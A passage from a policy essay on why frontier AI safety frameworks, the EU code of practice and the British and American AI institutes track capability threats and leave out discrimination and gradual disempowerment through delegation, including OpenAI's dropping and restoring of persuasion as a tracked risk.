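Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds, and none of those nine lists discrimination. The other three are from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and the Cohere and NVIDIA policies do list it. This pattern is to be expected if the exclusion claim is right, because discrimination usually consists of many individually small decisions, which are hard to express as a level of ability that a model reaches.

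Three policies are a small sample, though, and the companies differ in other ways. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which can face lawsuits if their software discriminates, so it has a commercial reason to list discrimination whatever form its policy takes. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA leave out delegation too, so capability thresholds alone cannot explain its absence.

The companies did not decide independently, so the agreement among their policies is also less impressive than it looks. METR introduced the concept of such policies in 2023. The first edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sixteen companies had already promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Companies also borrowed from each other. OpenAI based its criteria for tracking a risk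 partly on Meta's framework, and modelled its reports on capabilities and safeguards on Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also credits METR's original proposal.

METR and the safety teams at these companies seem similar to the group that Voß and Simons found around emissions trading. METR proposed the instrument, helps evaluate the models it applies to, and tracks who has adopted it. Such a group could spread one list of threats through an industry without anyone deciding to exclude other threats. The list could still be a good one, but because of the copying, twelve policies are much weaker evidence for it than twelve separate judgements would be.

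The list of threats has grown somewhat, for example when Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment to its framework. But the additions still concern what a model can do or tends to do. If the group had been looking for new problems to solve, as Kingdon's transit planners did, somebody would probably have proposed a delegation threshold by now. This fits Lascoumes and Le Galès's account of policy instruments better than it fits the idea of solutions in search of problems.

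### How discrimination left the EU's required list

The list of threats in the EU's code of practice changed over a few months of drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved discrimination to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and automated research no longer had its own entry. The final version, from July 2025, kept the other four as the risks that developers must always assess.

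The drafters kept large-scale manipulation and dropped discrimination and AI research, even though the two they dropped are easier to test, so the available tests did not determine the outcome. A developer can test for discrimination by giving a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Developers can also test parts of AI research, such as writing and running experiments. Testing for large-scale manipulation is much harder, because the effect depends on who runs the campaign, which channels they use and how the public reacts.

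A better explanation is that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while much simpler software can also discriminate. A drafter applying that condition would have had a legal reason to remove discrimination, though industry pressure for a shorter list may also have played a part. Neither explanation supports the idea that risks were dropped for lack of tests. A subtler influence is still possible, because the legal condition and the tools share a view of danger in which the most capable models matter most.

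Delegation was never on the required list, so the drafters can't have deleted it at a late stage. The published versions do not show whether anyone suggested it, so the history of the drafts explains little about why it is absent.

### Two governments narrowed their institutes

The British and American institutes are a useful comparison because they kept testing models while their political instructions changed. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

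The American institute moved towards security before the change of president. In November 2024, it set up a taskforce with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, to test models for national-security risks. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

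In early 2025 the governments' priorities changed suddenly and their institutes' remits followed, but the institutes' methods did not change suddenly. This is good evidence for a political explanation. The word "demonstrable" is the best clue that the tools had some influence too, because an official can more easily show a minister that a risk is real with a test result than with a forecast about the economy in 2035.

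The British institute's wider work is also evidence against the idea that the available tools kept other threats from getting attention. In May 2024, the government announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", meaning research on how society could withstand the effects of AI. The institute mainly tested models, but it was also funding research on harms that model tests could not measure.

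### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest case of a company including a risk in its tool and later removing it. In the first version of its scaling policy, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In one of OpenAI's persuasion tests, people compared a model's arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds.

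In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework says persuasion was removed because many of the challenges call for solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and because it doesn't meet the criteria for inclusion, which require a particular kind of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that specialists were divided over the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and emphasis on emerging threats, and others, including a former OpenAI employee, raising concerns.

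In the same update, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to its research categories, where it keeps working on threat models and measurements. It noted that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the list entirely, although it already had tests for it and did not say that persuasion was impossible to test. OpenAI may have thought that these tests tracked severe harm poorly, but that would have been a reason to do more research on them.

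The appeal to societal solutions is more relevant to delegation. OpenAI's strongest commitment, to withhold a model until its safeguards are good enough, makes sense when the company's own safeguards can reduce the danger. Withholding one model accomplishes less if most of the remedy has to come from electoral authorities, news media and legislators. The same reasoning would exclude delegation even if OpenAI had a perfect test for it. This supports a modified version of the exclusion claim, that a risk is excluded because the developer has no good response to it.

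This reasoning is open to objection even for persuasion. OpenAI includes a risk only if the harm is immediate or irremediable, and the damage from a misleading campaign usually seems repairable, but a sufficiently persuasive system might convince people that there was nothing to repair. Damage from economy-wide delegation could also go unrecognized, because a country that has lost its experienced staff may also have lost the people who could see what went wrong.

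Persuasion returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, because the EU's code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would be, and describes three tiers of capability for each. It sets no such tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It prefers monitoring how people use its models after release to testing the models beforehand.

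This sequence fits the exclusion claim better than the other documents do. OpenAI removed persuasion, a risk its main tool could do little about, from the policy that can stop a release, and only a legal list brought it back. In the meantime, OpenAI kept investigating influence operations and supporting state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, so it had not dropped the risk altogether.

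### Threats that gained attention without a tool

Research on persuasion also continued elsewhere. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A government body with a security remit was studying a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its main policy a year earlier.

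Gradual disempowerment fits the exclusion claim even less well, because it gained notice when nobody had a standard way to measure it or a rule that addressed it. Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. By July 2026, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, both at the research organisation RAND, were modelling how AI could erode people's ability to make decisions. In an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux described three ways this could happen. Automation can remove people from a decision, AI systems can join the group that decides, or AI can choose which options people see. He considers the last the most subtle, because people don't notice that an option is missing if they never knew about it.

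CBS News brought the subject to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was at the very top of his list, and that most people had not yet grasped that AI could take over just by doing what it is supposed to do. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called for "strategic friction", or deliberately keeping people involved at set points in a process.

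Both articles soon turn from the concern to ways of measuring it. Boudreaux would track how often people overrule an AI system's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks a system controls. The CBS News article suggests recording how much work, and what kind, people hand over to AI. Here people had a problem and were looking for a tool, the reverse of the order Cohen and colleagues described.

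Allan Dafoe's career is further evidence that the people behind the tools knew what the tools left out. He co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk, the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing for dangerous capabilities, and the 2026 paper by Goemans and colleagues on the limits of model-level governance. He was not the only one who knew. The 2019 article thanks OpenAI for institutional support, and also thanks Amanda Askell, who later joined Anthropic, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the British institute.

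So the tools did not keep experts from knowing about structural threats. Shevlane and colleagues openly left such risks out of scope because model tests reveal little about them. What the tests could measure therefore determined what their paper covered, and many later policies built on the same approach.

News coverage and conference papers also take little commitment. Delegation is still missing from the companies' lists and the code's required risks, and it is not a central task of any institute. Kingdon's observation about workable proposals may explain this better than any theory that people failed to see the threat. Officials who took gradual disempowerment seriously had no concrete plan for stopping it, so they had little to propose to a minister.

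But tools for parts of the problem did exist. The EU has restricted fully automated decisions about people under the GDPR since 2018, years before anyone tested GPT-4. Lawyers and data-protection authorities worked on those rules, while a largely separate group of machine-learning researchers and security specialists built the tools for frontier models. If the two groups had worked together more closely, the frontier policies might have covered more than the models, though this is hard to prove.

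### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even a clear imbalance in attention would not show what caused it. Suppose a funding body receives 50 proposals on weapons tests and 50 on delegation. It funds 40% of the weapons proposals and 20% of the delegation proposals, because the weapons proposals promise a measurable result. Each funded team brings in five proposals on the same subject the following year.

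| Year | Weapons: proposals | Weapons: funded | Delegation: proposals | Delegation: funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 200 | 80 | 50 | 10 |

After three years, weapons tests receive eight times as many grants as research on delegation, although the reviewers' preference was only two to one and never changed. But the table would look the same if the reviewers had preferred weapons research because they thought an attack was more likely, or because a ministry had asked for it, so an outsider could not infer their reason from the final numbers alone.

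Urgency is probably the strongest rival explanation. One attacker with the next model might kill thousands of people, while harm from delegation would take years to develop and might leave time to correct it. A sensible government with limited staff could start with weapons even if it had equally good tools for both. But urgency doesn't explain as well why so few governments have begun inexpensive preparatory work, such as asking banks how many decisions they leave to AI.

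Governments' **security priorities** closely match the changes at the two institutes. Ministries of defence and the interior already have budgets and staff for dealing with weapons and cyberattacks, but no ministry has them for dealing with the loss of human influence over the economy. These priorities cannot fully explain what the companies did, however, because METR had proposed scaling policies and Anthropic had adopted one before either institute existed.

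Some threats are also easier to study. A researcher can question a model over the internet and have results within days, whereas a study of delegation at banks needs access to their records and perhaps several years. Expertise matters too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that people concerned with misuse sought advice from fields such as biotechnology, while people concerned with accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Social scientists, apart from some economists, had been slow to take an interest. This explanation is hard to separate from the influence of the tools, because having a ready-made test also makes a threat easier to study.

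Finally, many people may doubt that economy-wide delegation to AI is a threat. Jedlička expects resistance to stop gradual disempowerment from unfolding as described, and Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions can keep people in control. Someone who agrees with them has no reason to list delegation as a threat. But doubt does not explain why people like Dafoe, who took structural risk seriously enough to write about it, still worked on tests that left it out.

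### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence would come from asking the people who wrote company policies, drafted the EU's code and founded the institutes which threats they had considered and why they left some out. "We had no way to test it" would support the claim that threats were excluded for lack of tools, while "it seemed decades away", "the minister wanted something else" and "I don't believe it" would support rival explanations. Memories are unreliable and people like to give respectable reasons, so drafts, meeting notes and comments from the time would be better evidence.

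A researcher could also run an experiment in which officials and grant reviewers read short descriptions of imaginary threats, each with the same likelihood, damage and time before it strikes. The researcher would tell half of them that a reliable test for the threat exists, and the other half that nobody has one. If the first group gave the threat much more money, that would show that the existence of a tool affects priorities. It would not show that the readers had made a mistake, because it can be reasonable to spend more where money will achieve more. The researcher would therefore also ask them how dangerous they thought the threat was. If the group without a test rated it as less dangerous, they would be wrongly treating the lack of a test as a sign of lower risk.

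California will provide a test, because the mass-layoff notices required from January 2027 will give it a regular count of job losses due to AI, which many other states lack. Researchers could compare the number of hearings, bills and investigations about AI and jobs before and after the first summaries of the notices appear, both in California and in states where firms adopt AI at a similar rate. A rise only in California would suggest that the count drew attention to the problem, whereas a similar rise in all the states would suggest that the problem had become more urgent. The comparison would have to allow for California's earlier trend, because its legislators passed the law when they were already concerned.

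OpenAI's revision of its scaling policy, which Constantin reported on in August 2026, may offer another clue. Since the previous version, Hackenburg and colleagues have published stronger evidence that AI can change what people do. If OpenAI restores persuasion to the policy, the obstacle may have been poor measurement. If it leaves persuasion out and again says the solution must come from society, the obstacle is probably that a developer has no good response of its own. In that case, a better measure of delegation would not be enough to get delegation into the policy either.
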